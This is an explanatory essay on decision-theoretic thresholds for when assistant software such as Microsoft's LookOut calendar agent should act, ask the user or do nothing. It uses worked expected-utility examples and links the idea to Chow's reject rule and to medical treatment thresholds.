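# Asking the user as a third option between acting and doing nothing

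## Choosing between acting and doing nothing

In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software may take the next step towards the user's goal. Eric Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) gives the example of a flight-booking program that first asks for the destination and lets the traveller interrupt to add a side trip. The term can also cover work other than conversation, if people and computers take turns contributing to it. Jiang and Arkin (2015) found no agreed definition, though most definitions include who contributes what and when.

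Software of this kind is often unsure what its user wants. If it guesses wrong, it may act and get in the way, or do nothing and leave the user to do the work alone. The simplest form of the problem has only these two options, and a little decision theory solves it.

### Agents against direct control

In the 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about whether the user or the software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two conferences in early 1997. Their *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) collects excerpts from the debates.

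Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, changes them in small reversible steps and sees the result at once. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which the user filtered with sliders and buttons. He wanted people to be able to predict what the machine would do, because he argued that they would take responsibility for the outcome only if they could. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on them without a command. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, read ahead of the user on the Web and suggested pages on the user's favourite subjects. Maes argued that the Web was too big and changed too much to lay out on a screen, and that most new users had no training. She also argued that people with too much to do have to delegate, and said she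 wouldn't fix her own car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and Shneiderman praised her demand that users understand and control their agents. They still disagreed partly because they had different kinds of cases in mind. Maes said she had chosen applications where an error does little harm, such as an unhelpful suggestion of a web page. Shneiderman, answering a question about cockpits and medical systems, described operators who switch off automation in an emergency because they cannot tell what it will do next. Neither offered a way to work out how harmful a mistake must be before an agent should hold back.

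In her introduction to the essays in Allen, Horvitz and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Marti Hearst proposed that mixed initiative was a more productive frame than a choice between total automation and user control. Horvitz's essay in the same collection, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, likewise argued for interweaving automation and user control. His conference paper of the same year added a way to calculate whether a system should act or do nothing.

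### LookOut

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) takes its examples from LookOut, a scheduling assistant that he and colleagues at Microsoft Research built on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. A user who received a message proposing a meeting normally had to open the calendar, find the day, enter the times and type a subject. LookOut tried to do this for the user, based on the text of the message.

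LookOut worked in two stages. When the user opened an email, a text classifier used the header, subject and body to estimate the goal probability p, the probability that the user wanted the service. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability of goal G given evidence E. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how strongly each feature of a text counts for one class or the other. Its first training set held about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half irrelevant. LookOut continued to collect examples during use. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, it stored that message as relevant.

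Depending on p, LookOut then waited, asked the user, or went straight to the second stage. In the second stage, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. It interpreted "tomorrow" in yesterday's email as today. When it could not find a definite time, it showed the likely day, week or month, so even a poor guess tended to leave the user near the right place in the calendar.

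Users could also call LookOut by clicking an icon, or set it to a manual mode in which it only displayed a red check mark when it would otherwise have acted. In its most sociable mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, accepted "yeah" or "go away" as an answer, and withdrew with an apologetic gesture if the user didn't respond.

Shneiderman ended the 1997 debate by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks. Horvitz's paper reports some data on when users are ready for an offer of help, but it doesn't report how often LookOut guessed correctly or how much time it saved. The case for LookOut's decision rule therefore depends on the reasoning behind it.

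### Expected utility and the four outcomes

The reasoning comes from expected utility theory, which describes how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

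The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the order of preference is the same, but leaving it at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The recommendation therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their ranking. The choice of unit and zero point doesn't matter, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes the recommendation.

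LookOut either acts or does not, and the user either wants the calendar or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz scores each one from zero to one. The values below are invented for illustration and use a scale from zero to ten, which leads to the same decisions with rounder numbers. A means the program acts, G means the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not".

| | User wants the calendar (G) | User does not want it (¬G) |
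|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it (A) | u(A,G) = 10 | u(A,¬G) = 4 |
| LookOut does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 6 | u(¬A,¬G) = 10 |

The user wants the calendar with probability p and does not want it with probability 1 − p. The two expected utilities are therefore:

EU(act) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Both equations use the same p, which assumes that opening the calendar does not change whether the user wants it. This assumption is roughly right for a scheduling assistant, but it would be less safe for a program whose suggestions make the user want what it offers.

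### The threshold for action

Only the differences within each column of the table matter to the choice. In the first column the difference is the cost of a miss, m, which is what the user loses when the system does nothing although the user wanted the service:

m = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) = 10 − 6 = 4

In the second column it is the cost of an unwanted action, f, which is what the user loses when the system acts although the user did not want the service:

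f = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) = 10 − 4 = 6

Subtracting the second expected utility from the first leaves

EU(act) − EU(do nothing) = p · m − (1 − p) · f

Acting is better when this is positive and worse when it is negative. The two options tie at the probability p* where p* · m = (1 − p*) · f, and solving for p* gives

p* = f / (m + f)

With m = 4 and f = 6, the threshold is 6/10 = 0.6. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for opening the calendar and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for leaving it shut, so LookOut should open it. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 4.2 for opening it and 1.2 for leaving it shut, so LookOut should leave it shut.

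At p = 0.55, the user probably wants the calendar, but acting has an expected loss of 2.7, compared with 2.2 for doing nothing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Acting on the more probable guess is always right only when both errors have the same loss, which puts the threshold at 0.5.

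Elkan also observes that only one degree of freedom in a two-by-two table of costs affects the decision. Here it is the ratio of f to m. The rule also requires both costs to be positive. If the service is no better than what the user would do unaided, m is zero or less and the program should never act. If acting unasked does no harm, the program may as well always act. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines, and this mistake can distort the ratio. For example, a designer who counts the time saved as a benefit of acting and again as a cost of not acting counts m twice, as 8, which wrongly lowers the threshold to 0.43.

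The same formula appeared earlier in medicine, as a rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which the benefit of treating a sick patient replaces m and the harm of treating a healthy one replaces f. Clinicians have not used the model widely, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on. The paper suggests several reasons, among them that people often violate expected utility theory and that earlier versions left out the decision-maker's own values. The second reason also applies to software. The algebra is sound for any m and f, but the answer suits a particular user only if m and f reflect that user's own values.

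LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. In a two-way choice, a user who wants LookOut to act only above a probability of 0.9 treats an unwanted calendar as nine times as bad as a missed one.

### Hurried users and absorbed users

The costs also change for one person in the course of a day. A user in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, so m rises and the threshold falls. A user deep in other work loses more when a calendar appears uninvited, so f rises and the threshold rises with it. Horvitz adds the case of a larger screen, on which an unneeded window covers less of what the user is looking at, so that f shrinks. With illustrative numbers again:

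| Situation | m | f | p* | Best choice at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | Do nothing |
| User in a hurry | 9 | 6 | 0.40 | Act |
| User absorbed in other work | 4 | 12 | 0.75 | Do nothing |
| Larger screen | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | Act |

A user can be hurried and absorbed at once. If this doubles the penalty for both kinds of mistake, to 8 and 12, the threshold returns to 0.6.

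The calculation is one of twelve design principles in Horvitz's paper, and most of the others affect p, m or f. Designers should account for uncertainty about the user's goals and let the system keep learning, which both improve p. Automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand, and users should be able to refine its results; both make a correct action worth more. Attention to timing, easy ways to reject a poor guess, good manners, and doing less when unsure all reduce f. Easy manual control reduces the loss from both a miss and an intrusion, because the user can summon or dismiss the service with one click. The remaining two principles are remembering recent interactions and using dialogue to resolve uncertainty.

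One objection to the rule concerns large stakes, because the formula doesn't limit m, and the threshold approaches zero as m grows. If f is still 6 and m is 594, the system should act on a one per cent chance that the user wants it to. This hardly matters for a calendar window, but it matters for software that can spend money or delete files. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the expected-utility comparison to agents built on large language models, but excludes external actions from it when the user's authorisation is unknown. Its reason is that a large enough benefit would outweigh a penalty for acting without permission. The exclusion seems right for such actions, because a high estimate that the user would be pleased is not the same as the user's permission.

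### Messages near the threshold

Even for low-stakes services, the two-way choice does badly when p is in the middle of the range. Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.6 to 100 messages and is well calibrated, meaning that its estimates match observed frequencies, so the user wants the calendar for 60 of them. The total loss is 240 whether LookOut always opens the calendar and is wrong 40 times, losing 6 each time, or never opens it and is wrong 60 times, losing 4 each time.

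The expected loss of the better option is highest at p*. This loss is the smaller of p · m and (1 − p) · f, so it rises until p reaches p* and falls after that. At p* it equals m · f / (m + f), which is 2.4 per message in the example, compared with 0.2 at p = 0.05 and 0.3 at p = 0.95.

Moving the threshold does not help with these messages, because reducing unwanted calendars increases missed ones, and vice versa. A better classifier would leave fewer messages near the threshold, but some emails are ambiguous to any reader who does not know the recipient's plans. LookOut could ask the recipient, who usually does know.

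## Asking as a third option with two thresholds

On the 100 messages with p = 0.6, LookOut lost 240 whether it always opened the calendar or never did. Suppose it asks each time instead, the user answers correctly, and each question causes the user a loss of 0.6 on the same scale. The total loss is then 60. At p = 0.95, opening the calendar without asking has an expected loss of only 0.3, so asking would be worse. Since asking is much better than guessing at some values of p and worse at others, a system needs a rule for when to ask.

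### Two more outcomes and a third line

Horvitz brings asking into the model by giving it two utilities of its own. With D for dialogue, u(D,G) is the utility of asking a user who wants the service and u(D,¬G) is the utility of asking a user who does not. The expected utility of asking has the same form as the other two:

EU(ask) = p · u(D,G) + (1 − p) · u(D,¬G)

Horvitz plots the expected utility of all three options against p on one graph, and each option forms a straight line. At the left end, p is zero and the user certainly does not want the service. At the right end, p is one and the user certainly does. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility at the left end and the lowest at the right, while acting has the lowest at the left and the highest at the right. Asking usually falls between them at both ends, because a needless question tends to bother the user less than a needless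 calendar window, and a user who wants the calendar would rather have it at once than answer a question first.

The best option at any p is the one whose line is highest there. As p increases, the best option changes from doing nothing to asking, and then to acting. Horvitz writes p*(¬A,D) for the lower threshold, where asking becomes better than doing nothing, and p*(D,A) for the upper threshold, where acting becomes better than asking. The range between them is the ask zone. Once a program has the two thresholds, it can choose an option by comparing p with them, without computing expected utilities while it runs.

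When p was below the lower threshold, LookOut waited. Between the thresholds, it asked whether the user would like to see the calendar or schedule an appointment, depending on the message. Above the upper threshold, in its most sociable mode, the animated character announced that it had a calendar view or a tentative appointment ready, then displayed it. Horvitz's patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (2003), gives examples of what raises or lowers p. A note wishing Bob luck with a new venture has a low p, while an announcement of a departmental meeting with a date and time has a high one. A message sent to the user alone usually has a higher p than the same message sent to a large group.

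The graph also works with more than three options, since each new option only adds a line. *Proactive Service Agents* lets an agent stay silent, ask, assist or act, where assisting means offering something the user can reject, such as a draft. The paper does not assume that the four always come in the same order as p rises.

### The thresholds in closed form

Horvitz graphs the two thresholds but gives no formulas for them. The algebra here needs two simplifying assumptions. First, the user always answers correctly and the system follows the answer, so asking always leads to the right outcome, with its utility reduced by an amount c. Second, c is the same whether or not the user wants the service. Real users sometimes answer carelessly, and a question bothers a busy user more than an idle one, but the simple case has the same structure as the realistic one.

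In the running example both correct outcomes have a utility of 10, so u(D,G) and u(D,¬G) are both 10 − c and the line for asking is flat. It is easier to work with losses, measured from the best outcome available in each case:

| Option | Loss if the user wants the service | Loss if the user does not | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | m | 0 | p · m |
| Ask | c | c | c |
| Act | 0 | f | (1 − p) · f |

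Asking is better than doing nothing when c < p · m, and better than acting when c < (1 − p) · f. Solving each inequality for p gives the two thresholds:

lower threshold = c / m

upper threshold = 1 − c / f

With m = 4, f = 6 and c = 0.6, the lower threshold is 0.6/4 = 0.15 and the upper threshold is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.90. LookOut should leave the calendar shut below 0.15, ask between 0.15 and 0.90, and open the calendar above 0.90. The expected losses confirm this:

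| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.7 | Do nothing |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 | Do nothing or ask |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Ask or act |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Act |

The same formulas appear in other fields under other names. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and cites Horvitz's thresholds as an earlier form of the idea. Derner takes the thresholds from Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which sorts cases into accept, defer and reject. In one example, an instruction is either clear or impossible for the robot to carry out. Executing an impossible instruction has a loss of 3, refusing a clear one has a loss of 4, and asking has a loss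 of 1 in either case. With f = 3, m = 4 and c = 1, the formulas above give thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3, which match Derner's table.

Derner's losses also include a case without a lower threshold, in which the instruction is either clear or ambiguous. Refusing always loses more than asking: 4 against 1 if the instruction is clear, and 3 against 0 if it is ambiguous. The robot therefore only has to choose between asking and executing, and it executes when the probability that the instruction is clear is above 5/6.

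### How much a question can cost

As c rises, the lower threshold moves up, the upper threshold moves down, and the ask zone shrinks from both sides.

| Cost of asking, c | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Width of the ask zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

At c = 2.4 the two thresholds meet at 0.6, which is p*, the single threshold from the choice between acting and doing nothing. To find the closing point for any m and f, set the two thresholds equal:

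c / m = 1 − c / f

c · (1/m + 1/f) = 1

c = m · f / (m + f)

At this cost the lower threshold is f / (m + f), which is p* again, so all three lines on the graph cross at one point. The closing cost is also the expected loss of the better guess at p*, where that loss is largest. If asking costs more than this, it is never the best option, because at every p one of the two guesses has a smaller expected loss.

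A question can therefore be less bad than either mistake and still not be worth asking. With c = 3, asking is less bad than a missed calendar (4) or an unwanted one (6), but c is above the limit of 2.4, so LookOut should never ask. When m and f are equal, the limit is half of either. When one is much larger than the other, the limit is close to the smaller one. If an unwanted action counts as 600 and a miss still counts as 4, a question is worth asking at some probabilities as long as c is below about 3.97.

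Beyond the closing point, the formulas no longer give the right decision, and a program has to check for this. At c = 3, the lower threshold is 0.75 and the upper one is 0.50. A program that acted whenever p was above the upper threshold would open the calendar at p = 0.55, where acting is better than asking but doing nothing is better than both. The program should go back to the single threshold of 0.6.

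### What changes when m or f changes

When the only options are acting and doing nothing, only the ratio of f to m matters. When asking is also an option, the sizes of f and m matter too, because each is compared with c, the loss from asking. The lower threshold depends only on c and m, and the upper threshold depends only on c and f.

This changes some of the earlier conclusions about users in different situations. The next table keeps c at 0.6 throughout, although a question would probably bother a hurried or absorbed user more.

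| Situation | m | f | Threshold without asking | Ask zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| User in a hurry | 9 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| User absorbed in other work | 4 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Larger screen | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Hurried and absorbed | 8 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.075 to 0.95 |

Without the option of asking, a user's hurry makes LookOut open the calendar at lower probabilities. With it, hurry makes LookOut ask at lower probabilities and doesn't change the threshold for opening the calendar. When the user is both hurried and absorbed, the penalties for both kinds of mistake double. The single threshold then stays the same, but if LookOut can ask, it does so at both lower and higher probabilities than before, because the penalty for asking hasn't increased.

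Derner finds the same pattern with dangerous instructions. In *CATWAY*, executing an unsafe instruction loses 20 and refusing a clear one loses 4. Asking loses 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to execute it. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19, refuses when it is below 2/5, and asks in between. Raising the loss of 20 to 100 moves the upper threshold to 98/99 and leaves the lower one at 2/5, so Derner concludes that the robot replaces some executions with questions but none with refusals.

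Asking also weakens the objection that very large benefits would justify acting on very small probabilities. With m = 594, f = 6 and c = 0.6, a system that can ask should ask from p = 0.001 and act only above 0.90, instead of acting from 0.01. The upper threshold does not depend on m. The objection returns when there is no time to ask, when nobody can answer, or when the designer has set f too low. If f is smaller than c, the upper threshold is negative and acting is better than asking at every p. The formulas also leave out that asking can get the user's authorisation for actions that need it, which no estimate of p can provide. *Proactive Service Agents* lists authorisation among the things an agent may ask for.

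### Chow's reject rule

Pattern recognition researchers had a rule of this kind almost thirty years before LookOut. A classifier normally assigns every item to a class, but it can also withhold a decision on items it is likely to get wrong, which is called rejection. Chow described the best way to do this in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule in its simplest form. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0, and a rejection, where the classifier withholds its decision, has a loss of c. The classifier should reject an item when the probability of the most likely class is 1 − c or less, and otherwise choose that class. With two classes, where p is the probability of one of them, it should reject when p is between c and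 1 − c. If c = 0.2, for example, it should reject when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

Chow's rule for two classes is the three-option model with m = f = 1. The lower threshold c/m becomes c, and the upper threshold 1 − c/f becomes 1 − c. The closing cost becomes 1/2, which matches the requirement in Charoenphakdee and colleagues' paper that c be below 0.5. At a cost of 0.5 or more, rejecting is never better than guessing the more likely class, because that guess is right at least half the time.

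Asking differs slightly from rejecting, though, in what c covers. When the system asks, the user's answer determines what it does next, and c covers only getting that answer. When a classifier rejects an item, it may hand the item to somebody else, and c then has to cover everything that happens afterwards, including that person's mistakes. The algebra is the same in both cases, but a value of c borrowed from a classifier may include losses that don't belong in c for a question.

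When both errors have equal losses, Chow's zone is symmetrical around 0.5, so one confidence level describes it. The calendar example needs two levels. LookOut should open the calendar only with at least 90 per cent confidence that the user wants it, but should leave it shut with at least 85 per cent confidence that the user does not. Requiring 90 per cent confidence for both decisions would make LookOut ask at p = 0.12, where asking has a loss of 0.6 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.48.

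*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to unequal costs, with two reject thresholds that must sum to at most one. The corresponding condition here is c/m + c/f ≤ 1, which restates the closing point. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule without thresholds: the classifier should abstain when the expected loss of its best prediction is greater than the cost of rejecting. LookOut should therefore ask whenever the smaller of p · m and (1 − p) · f is greater than c.

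Chow's paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and lowering the required confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 makes it decide 20 more messages by itself. Each of those decisions has a 10 to 11 per cent chance of being wrong, so the designer can predict about two more mistakes without knowing the correct answer for any of the 20. This prediction is less accurate if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

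The decision depends only on where p lies relative to the two thresholds, so a system does not need to know p itself. At c = 0.2, Chow's rule gives the same answer for a probability of 0.88 as for 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating probabilities, because the estimates from deep neural networks can be unreliable. In the two-class case, they replace the probability with two yes-or-no classifiers, each trained with different penalties for its two kinds of error. For LookOut, one classifier would decide whether p is above 0.15 and the other whether it is above 0.90.

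The drawback is that the losses then become part of the training, so a designer who wants different thresholds has to retrain the classifiers. Derner keeps the probability estimate separate from the losses, so an operator can change the robot's decisions by changing the losses, without retraining. This suits a program like LookOut better, because its users can change the losses whenever they like.

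### Thresholds that users choose

For LookOut's users, setting the two thresholds themselves was easier than entering utilities, since few people can say how many units of utility they lose when a calendar opens uninvited. To find the relative costs that a pair of thresholds implies, run the formulas backwards:

m = c / (lower threshold)

f = c / (1 − upper threshold)

The patent uses 0.4 and 0.7 as example thresholds, and describes a wary user who wants automatic action only above 90 per cent. The table below shows how bad each mistake is to the user, as implied by the thresholds and measured in questions. A value of 10 means the user finds one such mistake as bad as answering ten questions.

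| Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Implied cost of a miss | Implied cost of an unwanted action | Implied threshold without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 6.7 questions | 10 questions | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.5 questions | 3.3 questions | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.5 questions | 10 questions | 0.80 |

Once the system can ask, an upper threshold of 0.9 means that an unwanted action is ten times as bad as a question. It no longer means that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a miss, and it implies nothing about misses. Any two thresholds strictly between zero and one are consistent with some view of how bad each outcome is, provided that the lower threshold is below the upper one, so a program can't tell from the numbers alone that a user has made a mistake.

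Users can easily make mistakes when setting the two thresholds. The patent's wary user dislikes both unwanted questions and unwanted actions, so they raise the upper threshold. This prevents some unwanted actions, but every message between 0.7 and 0.9 that used to open the calendar now produces a question. To get fewer unwanted questions, the user would have to raise the lower threshold as well.

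Horvitz also describes a user who has come to trust the program, is tired of confirming its suggestions, and lowers the upper threshold to 0.7. If the user is tired of questions, c has risen, so the lower threshold should rise as the upper one falls. If mistakes matter less to the user now, f has fallen, and the lower threshold should stay where it is. If the user just means that the program guesses better now, neither threshold should move, because a better classifier gives more messages a probability near zero or one, and the program doesn't need to ask about those.

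Like Horvitz's model, Pauker and Kassirer's model of medical treatment replaces its single threshold with two when there is a third option, in this case a diagnostic test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for stable outpatients with HIV and possible tuberculosis of the lungs. Without a test, the threshold for treatment was a 74.5 per cent probability of tuberculosis. With a standard laboratory test available, doctors should test when the probability is between 6.2 and 96 per cent. These limits come from the test's error rates, not its cost.

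The paper also reviews studies that asked health workers for a treatment threshold and then calculated one from the harms and benefits. In Rwanda, 28 health workers gave an average threshold of 52.5 per cent, while the calculated values ranged from 2.7 to 11.9 per cent. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 health workers gave a typical threshold of 25 per cent, against calculated values of 2.0 to 5.9 per cent. A threshold of 52.5 per cent implies that an unnecessary course of treatment is slightly worse than an untreated case of tuberculosis, while one of 2.7 per cent implies that the untreated case is about 36 times as bad as the unnecessary treatment.

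It isn't obvious which number is wrong. De Rooij and colleagues calculated similar thresholds whether they used the health workers' own estimates or published ones, which suggests that the gap appears when people combine the harms and benefits into a threshold. That would favour the calculation. But clinicians also seem to give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent, and including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda from 2.8 to 11.9 per cent. A calculation without these may omit something clinicians care about. For a program like LookOut, a reasonable compromise is to let users set the thresholds and show them the trade-offs they imply, such as "one unwanted calendar = ten questions", so they can decide whether those are right.

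Another weakness of thresholds set by hand is that they stay fixed when the stakes change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed confidence thresholds in language-model agents as brittle, because designers have to tune them again for each task. For a calendar window with m = 4, f = 6 and c = 0.6, the formulas give thresholds of 0.15 and 0.90. If the same assistant also sends replies to invitations, and both kinds of mistake are ten times as bad there while c is still 0.6, the thresholds should be 0.015 and 0.99. An assistant that kept the old ones would send a reply at p = 0.95 without asking, for an expected loss of 3, compared with 0.6 for asking.

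## Why asking has a milder worst case and a lower best case

The upper threshold depends on two orderings that Horvitz says "typically" hold. An unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action, so u(D,¬G) is greater than u(A,¬G). A wanted action is worth less after a question than without one, so u(D,G) is less than u(A,G). In the running example, the user's utility is 9.4 after an unwanted question and 4 after an unwanted calendar. A wanted calendar is worth 10 without a question and 9.4 after one.

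These are assumptions about users, and the threshold depends on both. If asking about an unwanted action were worse than taking it, and asking before a wanted action were still slightly worse than just taking it, acting would be better than asking at every p. If users preferred to be asked even before actions they wanted, and asking about an unwanted action were still better than taking it, asking would be better at every p.

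### Three meanings of risk

It is tempting to call asking the less risky option, but "risk" has several meanings. It can mean how bad the worst outcome is, or how widely the outcomes spread around their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes how economists in the 1950s began to measure the riskiness of investments by this spread, using the standard deviation. In many technical fields, though, risk now means expected loss, the severity of a bad outcome multiplied by its probability. The options compare differently on each measure:

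| p | Option | Worst loss | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Do nothing | 4 | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | Ask | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | Act | 6 | 2.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | Do nothing | 4 | 0.87 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | Ask | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | Act | 6 | 1.31 | 0.3 |

At p = 0.75, asking is best on all three measures. At p = 0.95, asking still has the mildest worst case and no spread, but acting has half the expected loss of asking. Acting is therefore the better choice at 0.95, even though it can still lose 6.

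A program that based its choice only on the worst possible loss would ask about every message unless it was certain what the user wanted. Over 100 messages with p = 0.95, it would lose 60 by asking each time, whereas it would lose 30 by opening the calendar each time and being wrong five times. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used it to argue for a just society, but he assumed that the people choosing knew nothing about the probabilities. LookOut has an estimate of the probability, which maximin would not use.

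Spread alone is no better a guide. Doing nothing has a smaller spread than acting whenever p is between zero and one, because it can lose only 4 while acting can lose 6. Yet at p = 0.95, doing nothing has more than twelve times the expected loss of acting.

### How aversion to large losses widens the ask zone

Expected loss counts ten losses of 0.6 the same as one loss of 6, but some users would consider the single large loss worse. At p = 0.90, asking and acting both have an expected loss of 0.6, but asking always loses 0.6, while acting loses either 0 or 6. A user who dislikes large losses would prefer to be asked. The same is true at p = 0.15, where doing nothing has the same expected loss as asking but loses either 0 or 4. Aversion to large losses therefore widens the ask zone on both sides.

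A simple way to model this aversion is to square every loss before averaging. A question then counts as 0.36, a missed calendar as 16 and an unwanted one as 36. The lower threshold becomes 0.36/16 = 0.0225 and the upper threshold becomes 1 − 0.36/36 = 0.99. Other powers give milder or stronger aversion:

| Power applied to each loss | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no aversion) | 0.15 | 0.90 |
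| 1.5 | 0.058 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.999 |

As the power increases, the ask zone approaches the whole range from zero to one, which is the maximin rule again.

Squaring also raises the largest loss worth accepting to get an answer. At p = 0.75, acting has an expected squared loss of 0.25 × 36 = 9, the same as a certain loss of 3, so this user would accept up to that much to avoid a gamble that loses 1.5 on average. A question that causes a loss of 3 is never worth asking under the ordinary rule, but with squared losses it is the best option when p is between 0.56 and 0.75.

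Such aversion isn't clearly a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. Someone who counts every death equally and maximises expected utility must choose the second, but the entry treats being disproportionately cautious about large disasters as morally reasonable. The argument is much weaker for calendars. At p = 0.97, the user with squared losses answers 100 questions, for a total loss of 60, to avoid three unwanted windows that would have lost 18 in total.

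### Counting risk twice

Whether LookOut should use the wider zone depends on how the designer set its losses. Losses measured in seconds of the user's time leave out how the user feels about a small chance of a large loss, so the designer may need to add that.

In expected utility theory, people's choices between gambles usually determine the utilities, so the utilities already reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose someone is indifferent between €30 in cash and a ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning €100. An economist infers that €30 has half the utility of €100 for this person, and the person's aversion to risk appears as a curve in the graph of utility against money.

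The same thing happens when users set LookOut's thresholds themselves. If a cautious user chooses 0.0225 and 0.99, and asking a question carries a loss of 0.6, the implied losses are about 27 for a miss and 60 for an unwanted action. These losses already include the user's caution. If a designer then squares the thresholds' distances from 0 and 1 to be safe, the thresholds move to 0.0005 and 0.9999, and LookOut asks about almost everything. Even small changes near the end of the scale have a large effect. Raising the upper threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the implied loss from an unwanted action, from 60 to 120.

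Lowering the probability estimate is another poor substitute for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, which concerns what a person believes, from cautiousness, which concerns what a person chooses. If a designer subtracts 0.1 from every p, LookOut asks at a true p of 0.95, as intended. But at a true p of 0.20, it uses 0.10 and does nothing when it should ask. Pessimism about the user's goal only shifts the range in which LookOut asks towards higher probabilities, whereas caution widens that range.

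Some alternatives to expected utility theory put caution into the weights on outcomes. In Quiggin's 1982 theory, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on its rank from worst to best. A user might give an unwanted calendar a weight of 0.12 when its probability is 0.05. Acting then counts as a loss of 0.72, so asking is better. This counts risk aversion only once, provided that f does not already include it.

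A safety margin can also guard against failures that nobody can assign a probability to. This is part of why engineers often build bridges to carry two or three times the highest load they expect. A designer could likewise add a margin for unknown faults in a program, since the user's utilities don't cover those.

### Emergencies, private questions and trivial actions

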